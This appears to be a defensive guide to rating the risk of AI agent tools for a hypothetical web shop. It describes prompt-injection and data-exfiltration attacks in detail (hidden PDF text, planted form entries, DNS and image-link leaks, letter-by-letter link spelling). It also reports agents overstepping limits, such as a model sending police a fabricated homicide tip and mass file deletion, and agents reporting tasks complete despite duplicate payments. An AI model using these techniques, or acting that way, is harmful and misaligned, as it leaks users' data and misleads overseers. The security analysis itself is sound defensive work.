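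The program's risk scores are less useful than its lists of capabilities. The sandbox run gave five of the JavaScript servers the same score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to malicious tools. The test included no harmless servers, so it can't show how often the sandbox run would raise a false alarm. In another test, the program scanned 491 samples of tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description. It detected 367 of them (74.7%), but 92.3% of its risk ratings were low.

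Because Huang and colleagues tested samples that were dangerous by design, their results don't show how common over-privileged servers are in practice. Afsar summarizes two broader audits, though neither measures excess permissions directly. In one, Padilla tested 414 servers on the public internet and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. In the other, Chen and colleagues checked a sample of alerts from MCP security scanners by hand and confirmed fewer than half. It is therefore better to read the code after an alert than to reject the tool outright.

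### Reads with side effects

A tool can have an accurate name and still do more than its name suggests. The MCP specification contains a sample tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a query as free text and runs it on a database. SQL is the standard language for databases, and people often use "query" to mean a search. But the language also has commands to change records and delete whole tables. Suppose the developer of `search_orders` had built it this way to save time:

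- `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 1182` returns one order.
- `SELECT * FROM orders` returns every order the shop has ever taken.
- `DELETE FROM orders` erases them.

All three are valid arguments to the same tool. The runtime could reject any text that doesn't begin with `SELECT`, but in some databases a `SELECT` statement can call a stored function that changes data. A safer design accepts only an order number and puts it into a fixed query. The database account should also be read-only, in case the code has a fault.

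Fetching a web page can cause changes too. HTTP defines GET requests as safe, meaning essentially read-only, but site owners do not always follow this rule. A customer's email might contain a link that confirms a change of address or cancels a subscription as soon as anything opens it, so an agent that opened the link only to read the page would trigger the change or cancellation.

`read_inbox` may have a similar fault. In IMAP, a common protocol for reading email, fetching the body of a message normally marks it as read. If the shop's staff work through unread messages, any email the agent opened but didn't answer would disappear from their queue. The tool's developer can avoid this by using a variant of the fetch command that leaves the message unread. Until that change is made, the tool has an effect that staff are unlikely to notice in time, which puts it in tier 3 instead of tier 2.

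Browsers can do the most harm of these tools because they both display pages and submit forms. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models, including a false tip to the police about a murder. In an automated test in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), one of the pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer.

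To do this, the model must have had a browser or another tool that could send data to a website as well as fetch pages. Anyone who had listed that tool in an inventory as a way to read the web would have rated its risk too low.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, give out personal details, buy things or make destructive submissions. The company acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The tip form required none of the forbidden actions, unless the model recognized a false tip as destructive. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate incident from the same report, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

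The tip went to spam and the police did not investigate it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Unlike the instructions, this limit is enforced. A company whose agent needs the web could use a narrower limit, such as blocking every request except GET. That would stop the agent from submitting most web forms, though some use GET, and it would break searches on sites that use POST for them.

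### General-purpose tools

Browsers, shells (which run typed commands) and code interpreters are general-purpose tools: they give an agent access to an open-ended environment instead of one particular service. In a census for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage. General-purpose tools account for much of that rise.

The census began with 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub and Smithery, an MCP server registry. After removing duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars and entries that were not MCP servers, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and each server as narrow or general-purpose. Fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools to check the tool classifications and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Six experts checked the server classifications and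 agreed 72% of the time, so the figures for general-purpose tools are less certain.

General-purpose tools made up 14.3% of the published tools but 45.4% of downloads. Their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50% over the 16 months, and 94% of the downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that could take actions.

These are shares of downloads, not of calls. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. A developer who installs a browser server on ten new virtual machines adds ten downloads even if no agent ever opens a page. The data also leave out ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect the tools developers are trying out rather than those in routine use.

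General-purpose tools are hard to rate because their arguments can contain, or point to, whole programs. If an agent asks a shell to run `python tidy.py`, the script could sort a folder or send the customer database to a stranger, and the agent may have written it ten calls earlier. A list of permitted commands doesn't solve the problem, because a command like `find`, which normally searches for files, can also delete them (`find . -delete`). An unconfined shell or code interpreter belongs in tier 4, whatever the agent normally uses it for, because the runtime usually can't rule out the conditions for that tier.

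A browser's worst case depends partly on which accounts it is signed in to. If the shop gave its agent a browser signed in to the payment service, the agent could pay refunds on that service's web page, bypassing `issue_refund` and every limit in that tool's code.

Putting these tools in tier 4 has a drawback, because the agent may use them constantly. Stein expects reviewing the calls to become hard work for users if general-purpose tools keep spreading. Confining the tool is usually better, because it limits the damage the agent can do. Suppose the shop runs a Python interpreter in a container with no network connection, no credentials and only a copy of last month's sales totals. The worst the agent can do is spoil the copy, which staff can replace, so the calls fit tier 2. The same interpreter with the payment system's password would be in tier 4.

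The confinement has to cover the tool itself. For example, a shell from an MCP server would run outside Codex's sandbox. For a browser, the shop could use a fresh profile without saved logins, allow only certain sites and block form submissions.

### A checking procedure

The shop can check each tool in four steps, beginning with the account permissions, which limit the damage even if the code is faulty.

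1. **List the tool's credentials and what they permit.** The shop should find out what the account behind `search_orders` can do, and try a harmless write on a test copy of the database to confirm that it fails. If the account can change orders, staff should replace it with one that can only read them. They should do this before rating the tool, because the permissions may be broader than anyone intended.

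2. **Read the code.** The reviewer looks for anything that writes data, runs commands or contacts another system, and checks whether free text from the agent can reach a database or a shell. A scanner can speed this up if it supports the language. With a server that another company hosts, the shop can't confirm which code is running. It should assume that the operator can keep any data the agent sends and use any credentials the shop provides.

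3. **Run the tool in a sandbox.** The shop gives the tool a copy of the database, a dummy inbox and test payment cards, then compares the data before and after each call and records every network connection. This is how it would discover that `read_inbox` marks messages as read. The arguments should include hostile ones, such as a customer name that contains an SQL command. A trial covers only the calls that someone thought to make, and a malicious tool could behave well until it is in production, so the limits on its account and network access should stay in place afterwards.

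4. **Rate the tool again after every update.** This includes changes to its permissions as well as its code. A new tool, or one whose definition has changed, should go into tier 4 until someone has repeated the other steps.

Updates to tools are easy to miss. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server change its list of tools, but the protocol's notification of such changes goes only to clients that have subscribed to it. The notification also covers only the list, so a developer could rewrite the code behind `search_orders` without triggering it. Tool descriptions don't reliably reveal such rewrites either. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions.

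The shop can pin the version of any package it installs itself and update only after a new check. It can also save a copy of each tool's definition and have the runtime compare it with the current definition whenever it fetches the tool list. Neither measure reveals new code on a server that someone else hosts. For such a server, the shop has to repeat the sandbox run on a schedule, using a test account, and accept that the tool may change between runs.

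## Rating tools that read data

A tool that only reads data can belong in a high tier, because the harm from a read usually comes later, when the agent uses what it has read. A sandbox run can confirm that `search_orders` changes nothing, but not that it is harmless. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that reading sensitive data may leave a system unchanged and still lead to an irreversible disclosure.

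### Four hazards of reading

The most obvious hazard of a tool that reads data is that it gives the agent private data, which any later call can leak. OpenAI advises developers to let users approve every MCP call, including reads. Checking only the calls that send something is less safe. In the enterprise guide's example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply. The approval can stop a bad reply, but the agent has still read the records and could disclose them through another tool.

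The shop's table measures exposure by the number of customers, which works for order histories. That number would be a poor measure for passwords or medical notes, where exposing one record can do serious harm. A company whose tools return such data should put even a one-record read in tier 3.

Reading data can also expose an agent to hostile instructions. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably tell which to obey. A planted instruction may only trigger another read. The security vendor Reco put a note in a customer record and had an agent running Claude Fable 5 draft a follow-up message. The agent looked up a different company's sales deal, as the note directed, even though its system prompt told it never to follow instructions in such notes. One success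 in a vendor's test doesn't show how often this happens. The lookup alone could have caused a leak if the person using the agent had no right to see that deal.

False information can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Suppose a customer falsely writes that staff promised a full refund. A filter for hostile commands would find nothing, and the agent might believe the claim. Outdated information can also mislead the agent. If a delivery status is a day old, the agent could refund a parcel that has arrived. OpenAI's guide also lists "context and memory poisoning", where harmful text keeps its influence across tasks or users. If the agent saved the customer's claim as a note on the account, it would read the note a month later as the shop's own record. The shop can reduce this risk by checking claims against a source that customers can't edit, such as the courier's tracking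 data, before it pays.

Bulk reading makes any leak larger, and an agent can do it without an attacker prompting it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. A tool that returned only the setting the assistant needed would have exposed much less.

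A limit on each call does not prevent bulk reading. If `search_orders` returns one order at a time and the shop numbers its orders in sequence, an agent can start at 1182 and request each order in turn. The runtime therefore has to count customers over the whole session. The call that returns an eleventh customer's order takes the session past the table's limit of ten, so it belongs in tier 3.

### The lethal trifecta

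Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The shop's agent has all of them:

- access to private data, through `search_orders`;
- exposure to untrusted content, through `read_inbox`;
- a way to communicate with the outside, through `send_email`.

An attacker could email the shop with instructions to look up other customers' orders and send them to the attacker's address. All three tools would work as designed, so checking each one separately would find no fault.

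Removing any one capability from the agent prevents this kind of theft, but that can take more than removing one tool. Without `search_orders`, for example, the agent could still leak private data from the inbox, which also holds other customers' emails.

Willison argues that removing a capability is the only safe course for people who combine tools themselves. Some vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but he considers that inadequate for security, because attackers can look for the other 5%. His post lists more than fifteen products in which researchers had found such leaks by June 2025, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose flaw became known as EchoLeak. Vendors fixed most of the leaks promptly, usually by closing the route the data took out.

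An agent that lacks one of the three capabilities can still be dangerous, because the trifecta covers only data theft by an attacker. An injected email can make an agent pay a refund without sending any data out, and the coding assistant that leaked passwords did so because of a missing file, not an attack.

Avoiding the trifecta also rules out a lot of useful work. An agent needs all three capabilities to answer strangers' emails from private records. A coding agent also needs them to read public bug reports, consult private code and publish changes. GitHub's MCP server combined these capabilities in one product, and researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker could use a public report to extract private code.

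### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta but covers more than theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

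An agent that needs all three in one session should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Because C includes changes, the rule applies to a refund triggered by prompt injection as well as to a data leak. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025).

Meta uses the example of an email assistant, which can give up any one of the properties. The last column shows how each option would apply to the shop.

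| Property removed | Meta's email assistant | Effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads email only from trustworthy senders | The agent ignores most customers |
| B | Has no sensitive data or systems | The agent can explain the returns policy but can't look up an order |
| C | Sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Staff check every reply to a customer |

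Only the last option leaves the shop with a useful support agent, but it brings back much of the work the agent was meant to save. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as background jobs where stopping to wait for a person is disruptive.

The rule also permits some dangerous designs. Soon after praising it, Willison added that A and C together can do harm even without B. For example, an agent that reads a shop's product reviews and posts public replies might have no private data, but a planted review could make it post a link to a scam. Meta could call the shop's public page a sensitive system, but then almost anything worth changing would count as B, and the rule would be harder to apply.

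Even an agent that follows the advice to send only to trusted recipients can leak data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from his blog, includes a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork from May 2026. The agent could email its own user without approval, and those emails could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened an email, the request for the image could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

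Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other protections. It does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in a reply. A user may also approve a dangerous action without reading it.

### Reads that send data out

Fetching a web page also sends data, because the agent's request includes the page's address, which can contain private information. If the agent requests an address that ends in a customer's name, the site's owner can read the name in the server's log. A read-only tool can therefore still provide the outward communication that an attacker needs.

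Search tools can leak data in the same way. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram reported an attack on the agent in Notion, a workplace app for notes and documents. A PDF with hidden text led the agent to read a list of clients and their revenue, put the data into a web address, and submit the address as a search query, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Willison suggested that Notion stop its search tool from accepting web addresses.

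Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, had to close two such routes in a year. Companies can put a Salesforce form on their websites, and whatever a stranger enters goes into their customer database. Willison describes a leak that Noma Security reported in September 2025. When an employee asked the Salesforce agent about a form entry, text planted in the entry made the agent include an image whose address contained customers' email addresses. Salesforce's software blocked images from unknown sites, but its list of permitted sites included an expired domain that the researchers had bought. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control called Trusted URLs, which stops the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

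A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs bypassed that control. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that they used the same kind of form to extract company names and deal sizes through the domain name system (DNS). Software uses DNS to find the server behind a web address, and the lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner controls, so an attacker can collect data hidden in the domain name even if no page loads. The victim didn't have to click anything, and the attacker never logged in. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

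These cases also show that text in a company's own database may come from a stranger. A customer's delivery notes are as untrusted as an email, even though `search_orders` returns them from the shop's own records.

Restricting the addresses a tool can open helps, but data can still leak if the rule is too loose. Anthropic allowed the page-fetching tool in its Claude chat app to open only exact addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. This kept the model from making up an address that contained, for example, a customer's name. Willison recounts how Ayush Paul defeated this in July 2026 with a site that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. The model followed these links one after another to spell out private facts from its memory of earlier chats, which gave Paul the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic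 has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched, so it can no longer browse a site from one page to the next.

A list of approved destinations can also fail to stop data theft. In January 2026, researchers at Prompt Armor found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect to Anthropic's own servers, which were on its approved list. An injection could give the agent an attacker's key for those servers, and the agent would upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

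OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, goes further by cutting off most of the routes by which data could leave. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. The setting also turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and limits images, according to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*. Search results may be missing or out of date, which increases the risk of acting on false information. Injections can still get in through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort an answer.

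The same page advises administrators on which connected apps to allow for people who use the setting. It rates reads from trusted apps as medium risk, because they supply data that an attacker may want, although the attacker is unlikely to get data out through them. Reads from untrusted apps are high risk. The shop could likewise give `search_orders` a higher tier if another company ran the server, since that company would see every query.

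### How many tools can form a leak chain

Many tools can bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, but few can do all three. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. A language model judged from each tool's description whether it had any of these capabilities, and reviewers checked the model's answers. The researchers then ran the 5,666 tools that looked risky from their descriptions and confirmed that 1,062 had at least one of the capabilities.

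| Capability | Confirmed tools |
|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 |
| Reads private data | 406 |
| Sends data out | 190 |
| All three | 2 |

Only 19 tools had more than one capability, so a company that checked each tool for the full chain would find almost nothing. Of the 370 servers that offered at least one of these tools, only two covered all three capabilities. In most cases, the user completes the chain by installing several servers. The true numbers are probably higher, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers could not easily get, and others did not run reliably.

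Zhao and colleagues tested ten such chains, which they built from popular tools. They planted instructions where the first tool would read them, then made an ordinary request. They ran each chain ten times in the coding program Cursor, which was set to act without approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 runs. The chain that never leaked joined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for music collections. The researchers think these tools were too unrelated for the model to move naturally from one to the next. The shop's tools are closely related, because the agent's normal job is to read an email, look up an order and reply.

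The model made a large difference. On one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most runs. All four models date from 2025.

### How often injections succeed

The best models have become much harder to fool with prompt injection in 2026. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers the later Opus 5. Willison describes a test of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs.

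| Model | What the attackers tried | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts on a coding agent in a constrained environment | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | One attempt on an agent that operates a screen, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 attempts on the same agent | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | Up to 15 attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 5.5% |
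| Opus 5 | Up to 15 attempts on the same benchmark | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | 129 scenarios for a browser agent | 0% |
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 720 attempts on Claude Code in auto mode, in July 2026 | 0% |

Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. A company with a strong current model therefore faces a much smaller risk than the 2025 tests suggest. But the results for Opus 4.6 show that a score for one kind of agent may not apply to another, so a shop that lets its agent use a browser can't rely on a test of coding agents.

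A success rate of zero in a test also doesn't rule out successful attacks. The 720 attempts on Claude Code covered 72 scenarios. If those were a random sample of possible attacks, and 4% of all possible attacks worked, the chance of finding none that worked would still be about 5% (0.96^72). Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random. Willison describes an attack that he doubts auto mode could stop, in which a software package's setup instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals the data. Running the second package looks like an ordinary setup step.

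Attackers can also adapt. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences with attacks that they kept revising. Willison reports that the attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. Attackers can also simply try again, since anyone can send the shop another email for free. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 test on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long out of date, in which the average success rate over five tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

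A low attack success rate makes leaks less frequent but does little to limit their size. For illustration, if 50 attackers a month each sent the shop 15 emails and 2% of the attackers succeeded, as on the Gray Swan benchmark, the shop would have one leak a month on average. If the agent could look up any order, that leak could include every customer. CAISI similarly says that tasks that steal data in bulk deserve attention even when they rarely succeed.

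### The tier of a whole session

Model Context Protocol concludes that a tool's risk depends on the session, because users combine tools from several servers. For example, the danger of `search_emails` depends on what else the agent can use. The session can therefore affect a tool's tier.

Looking up order 1182 without its delivery notes is in tier 1 if the session has only `search_orders`. Opening an email is in tier 2 if the session has only `read_inbox`. A session with both tools stays in tier 2 as long as it involves no more than ten customers. A planted instruction could distort what the agent tells the staff, but neither tool can send data outside the shop.

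Adding `send_email` changes the rating. An email to one customer is normally in tier 3. But if the agent can look up any order and has read a stranger's text, the runtime can't rule out that the email contains the orders of more than ten people. Such a leak would be irreversible and affect all of them, so the email belongs in tier 4. Searching the email for order data doesn't justify a lower tier, because the agent could encode the data.

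The shop could easily rate each session before it starts by the tools available in it, but its agent always has all three tools, so every reply to a customer would be in tier 4. The runtime can be more precise if it records whose data the session has read, whether the session has taken in any text from outsiders, and where each new call can send data. If the session has read only the data of the customer it is replying to, the reply can stay in tier 3.

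This works only if the runtime has a complete list of the tools that can send data out. For the shop, that list would include `send_email` and any tool that fetches web pages or searches the web. The sensitivity labels that some MCP developers have proposed would help, but for now the shop has to record this information in its own inventory.

### Restricting calls after untrusted content

With these records, the runtime can block any call that could send private data out after a session has read untrusted content, or hold the call until a person approves it. Security engineers call such a session tainted. The rule is enforced in code, so it still works when the model has been fooled. The shop can also apply it to calls that change things, since an email with injected instructions could ask for a refund.

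The restriction has to last until the session ends, because the planted text stays in the prompt and may survive even if the runtime condenses the conversation. Starting a new session with an empty context removes the text, but any notes the agent saved in the old session are also untrusted.

Meta describes a version of the rule for research agents. An agent can begin by browsing the internet without access to private data, then switch to reading internal systems once the runtime has turned off its outward communication. It can use what it found online to analyse internal data, but it can't go back to the web, because it has already read text that could contain an injection. Model Context Protocol instead suggests blocking tools that reach outside systems once a session has read any private data. This also stops data from leaking through searches and page fetches.

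The basic rule would take up a lot of staff time at the shop. Almost every session begins with a customer's email, so nearly all sessions would be tainted from the first call. If each of the 8,000 monthly refunds led to one reply and a member of staff spent 30 seconds checking it, the checks would take about 67 hours a month (illustrative figures). Many of these checks would be wasted, because most emails contain no attack.

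The shop can avoid most of these checks by limiting what a tainted session can leak. The runtime would let `search_orders` return only the orders of the customer who wrote the email, and `read_inbox` open only that customer's messages. It would let `send_email` write only to the address on that customer's account. An injection could then make the agent send customers their own data, which does little harm. If someone forged a customer's address, the reply would still go to the real customer. The emails should also be plain text, so that they can't load an image from an attacker's site. The limits would block some legitimate requests, such as a question about a gift that someone else ordered, and staff would have to handle those.

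Another option is to keep the stranger's text away from the agent. OpenAI recommends extracting only specific fields from outside content. In the shop, a separate model call with no tools could read each email and return an order number and one of five request types, such as "parcel missing". The support agent would see only those two fields, which leave little room for a planted instruction. But it would miss everything else the customer wrote, including any explanation needed to handle an unusual case. False claims would still reach the agent, because the model call could return "parcel missing" even if the parcel had arrived.

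## Rating tools that change records or act in the world

A false claim that a parcel is missing costs the shop nothing until the agent acts on it, for example by paying a refund. The harm then depends on what the tool call changes and whether anyone can undo the change.

### Why "write" is too coarse a class

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide tools more finely than "read" and "write", by what it takes to recover from a call that worked as requested. They rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers:

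| Level | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | 115 |

A single "write" label would put the 31 restorable tools in the same class as the 115 irreversible ones. MCP's hints are only a little better. When the researchers converted the hints of 481 tools into these levels, 118 tools got a different level from the one in their registry. The hints can't express compensation, so the conversion misplaced every compensable tool.

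The registry's ratings are draft judgments that the researchers made with AI help. Sufi later reviewed a sample of the tools, also with AI suggestions, and only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher. Raters can disagree about the same tool if they assume different things about who will see its effects or who is available to undo them.

Waghmare and Sufi define a change as "restorable" if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the user already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A change to a delivery address meets these conditions only until the courier collects the parcel.

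### Eight kinds of write, from least to most dangerous

The ranking below is based on the usual harm from one wrong call and how hard it is to put right. The last column gives the usual tier in the shop's table.

| Action | How to put it right | What may remain | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Save a draft | Delete it | Nothing, if nobody has sent it | 2 |
| 2. Edit a file under version control | Restore the earlier version | Little, if nobody has used the file | 2 |
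| 3. Change a live record | Write the old value back | Whatever people and programs did because of the wrong value | 2 or 3 |
| 4. Send a message to an outsider | Send a correction | The recipient still knows what it said | 3 or 4 |
| 5. Make a payment | Ask for the money back | Money that the recipient keeps | 3 or 4 |
| 6. Delete something permanently | Rebuild it from other sources | Gaps in the data | 3 or 4 |
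| 7. Change permissions | Withdraw the permission | Everything that someone did with it | 4 |
| 8. Move a physical object | Repair the damage | Injuries | 4 |

Drafts and edits under version control rank lowest in risk because a person can review them before they take effect. In auto mode, Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a classifier check, since developers can review those edits through version control. A change to a live record can take effect before anyone reviews it. If an agent saves a new shipping address, for example, the warehouse may print a label from it a minute later.

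Messages and payments are harder to rank. Waghmare and Sufi class a message that has reached an outsider as irreversible, but a payment that the shop could reliably get back would be only compensable. On reversibility alone, the message would rank as riskier. But they also warn that reversibility is no substitute for severity. A mistaken email to one customer usually requires an apology, while a mistaken payment loses money, and payments attract attackers. An email that contains other customers' orders belongs with the worst deletions.

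Permanent deletion ranks above payment because the harm it can do has no obvious upper limit. When the shop finds a wrong refund, it knows how much money it lost, but it may not realize that a deleted record mattered until a tax inspector asks for it.

A change to permissions ranks near the top for risk because it raises the worst case for every later call, even though nothing breaks when the agent makes it. An agent that gives itself the right to delete orders makes its other tools more dangerous. Auto mode's default rules block Claude Code from altering its own permission settings or disabling logs.

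Physical movement comes last because it can injure someone, and restoring a backup can't undo an injury. The shop's agent can't move anything, but some agents apparently can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a group of tool calls for moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories, though some of the calls in the study may have been simulations. The shop's table doesn't cover changing permissions or moving physical objects, so a company whose agent can do either should add it to tier 4.

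This order is for typical calls, and the arguments can reverse it. A $5 refund does less harm than an email to 200 customers.

### A formula for expected loss

A simple formula makes it possible to compare tools in dollars:

expected loss per call = *p* × *h* × *u*

- ***p* is the chance that a call is wrong.** It may have the wrong target or amount, repeat an earlier call, or do something nobody authorized. The best source is a random sample of past calls that staff check by hand, because complaints reveal only the mistakes that people noticed. A clean sample doesn't mean *p* is zero, since 300 calls would contain no errors about 5% of the time even if 1% of all calls were wrong.
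- ***h* is the harm from one wrong call if nobody undoes any of it.** It includes staff time and compensation as well as the money that moved. The shop can start from what similar mistakes by its human staff have cost. It should use the average over all wrong calls, including the rare expensive ones.
- ***u* is the share of that harm that staff can no longer recover by the time they notice.** The shop can estimate it by practising the undo on test data and by checking its records for how long past mistakes went unnoticed.

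Suppose the agent gets 1% of address changes wrong, 30% of the affected parcels leave before anyone notices, and each misdirected parcel costs $60. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.3 × $60, or 18 cents per change.

People are often optimistic about *u* because they imagine catching a mistake halfway through. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly wiped 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or more than 460 a second. At that speed, nobody could have stopped the deletion in time to save much, so the loss depended on whether copies existed.

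The formula's serious weakness is that it gives only an average. A tool with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying data worth $5 million has an expected loss of $5 per call, the same as a tool that wastes $5 every time. The shop could budget for the waste, but losing the data might put it out of business. The formula is also hard to apply to attacks, because *p* then depends on how hard the attacker tries. It is useful for comparing tools and deciding which improvements are worth paying for, but a tier still needs limits based on the worst case.

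### The shop's duplicate refunds

Suppose 2% of the shop's 8,000 monthly refunds time out after the payment service has paid them. The runtime gets no reply and tries again, so 160 customers receive the money twice. At $60 each, the duplicates cost $9,600 a month. In the formula, *p* is 0.02, *h* is $60 and *u* is 1, which gives $1.20 per call.

Setting *u* to 1 is only slightly pessimistic. The payment company Stripe gives sellers "a very short window" to cancel a refund, according to its *Canceling a refund*. After that, sellers have to ask customers to pay the same amount again, and some will ignore the request. If a quarter of the customers paid, the loss would still be $7,200.

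Some payment services would prevent part of this loss. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that refunds can't add up to more than the original charge, so a second full refund would fail. The $9,600 figure therefore applies only to partial refunds, such as $60 back on a $150 order, or to a method without this check, such as store credit.

An idempotency key removes the duplicates as follows:

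1. Before the first attempt, the runtime creates a unique key for this refund and saves it with the case.
2. The runtime sends the request with the key. The payment service pays $60 and stores the result under the key, but its reply never arrives.
3. The runtime sends the same request again with the same key.
4. The service recognizes the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

The 160 duplicates and the $9,600 disappear if the runtime follows the service's rules. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to retry with unchanged arguments and only within 24 hours, because Stripe may delete the key after that and treat a retry as a new request. Version 2 of its API has a 30-day window. If the outcome is still unknown after a day, the shop should look up the refund instead of trying again. It should also create one key per refund, not one per order. A customer with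 two broken plates might deserve two $20 refunds on the same order, and a key made from the order number and amount would make the service ignore the second.

### Can a careful agent do without keys?

A good model might avoid duplicates by checking whether the payment went through before retrying. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing and email. Nine recent models worked through 25,930 episodes, most with a deliberate fault. The sandbox recorded every effect so that no duplicate would be missed.

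When a write had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing, tried again and caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, there were duplicates in 74% of episodes. The agent saw no error, so it had no reason to check.

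Better models can't fully solve this, as Li proves. After a timeout, the agent can't tell whether its request was lost or is merely late. An agent that always finishes the task must resend a lost request, so it will also resend a late one, and if the delay is long enough, both requests will take effect. The agent could avoid this by waiting before it checks whether the first request took effect, but only if it knows the longest possible delay.

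Li tested agents with delays of 40 seconds to two hours. Agents that had to wait an hour before checking still caused duplicates in 16% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes of simulated time. When software automatically attached a key to every write, duplicates fell to 6% of episodes and the average episode took a minute and a half.

In a wider test with four models, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every write accepted a key. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key on a retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The shop's runtime, not the model, should therefore create the key.

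The shop also can't rely on the agent to report duplicates. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Comparing the payment records with the list of approved refunds each day would be a better check. Li's percentages apply only once a fault has occurred, so the shop would have to measure its own rate of timeouts.

### Adding a cap and a delay

An idempotency key does not prevent a refund that was wrong from the start. Suppose the shop also issues eight refunds a month to the wrong customer and one injected refund of $5,000, as in the earlier example. The table shows the expected monthly loss as the shop adds controls (all figures are illustrative).

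| Controls | Duplicates | Wrong customer | Attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9,600 | $480 | $5,000 | $15,080 |
| Key | $0 | $480 | $5,000 | $5,480 |
| Key and cap | $0 | $480 | $500 | $980 |
| Key, cap and delay | $0 | $120 | $125 | $245 |

The cap, set in the code of `issue_refund`, limits refunds to $500 per customer per day, and staff handle anything larger. It reduces *h* for the attack but not for the honest mistakes, which are all below the cap. An attacker could use several accounts, so the shop might also limit total refunds across all customers. Refunds average $16,000 a day. A daily limit of $25,000 would stop a runaway agent within hours, but it would also delay genuine refunds in the busy weeks after Christmas.

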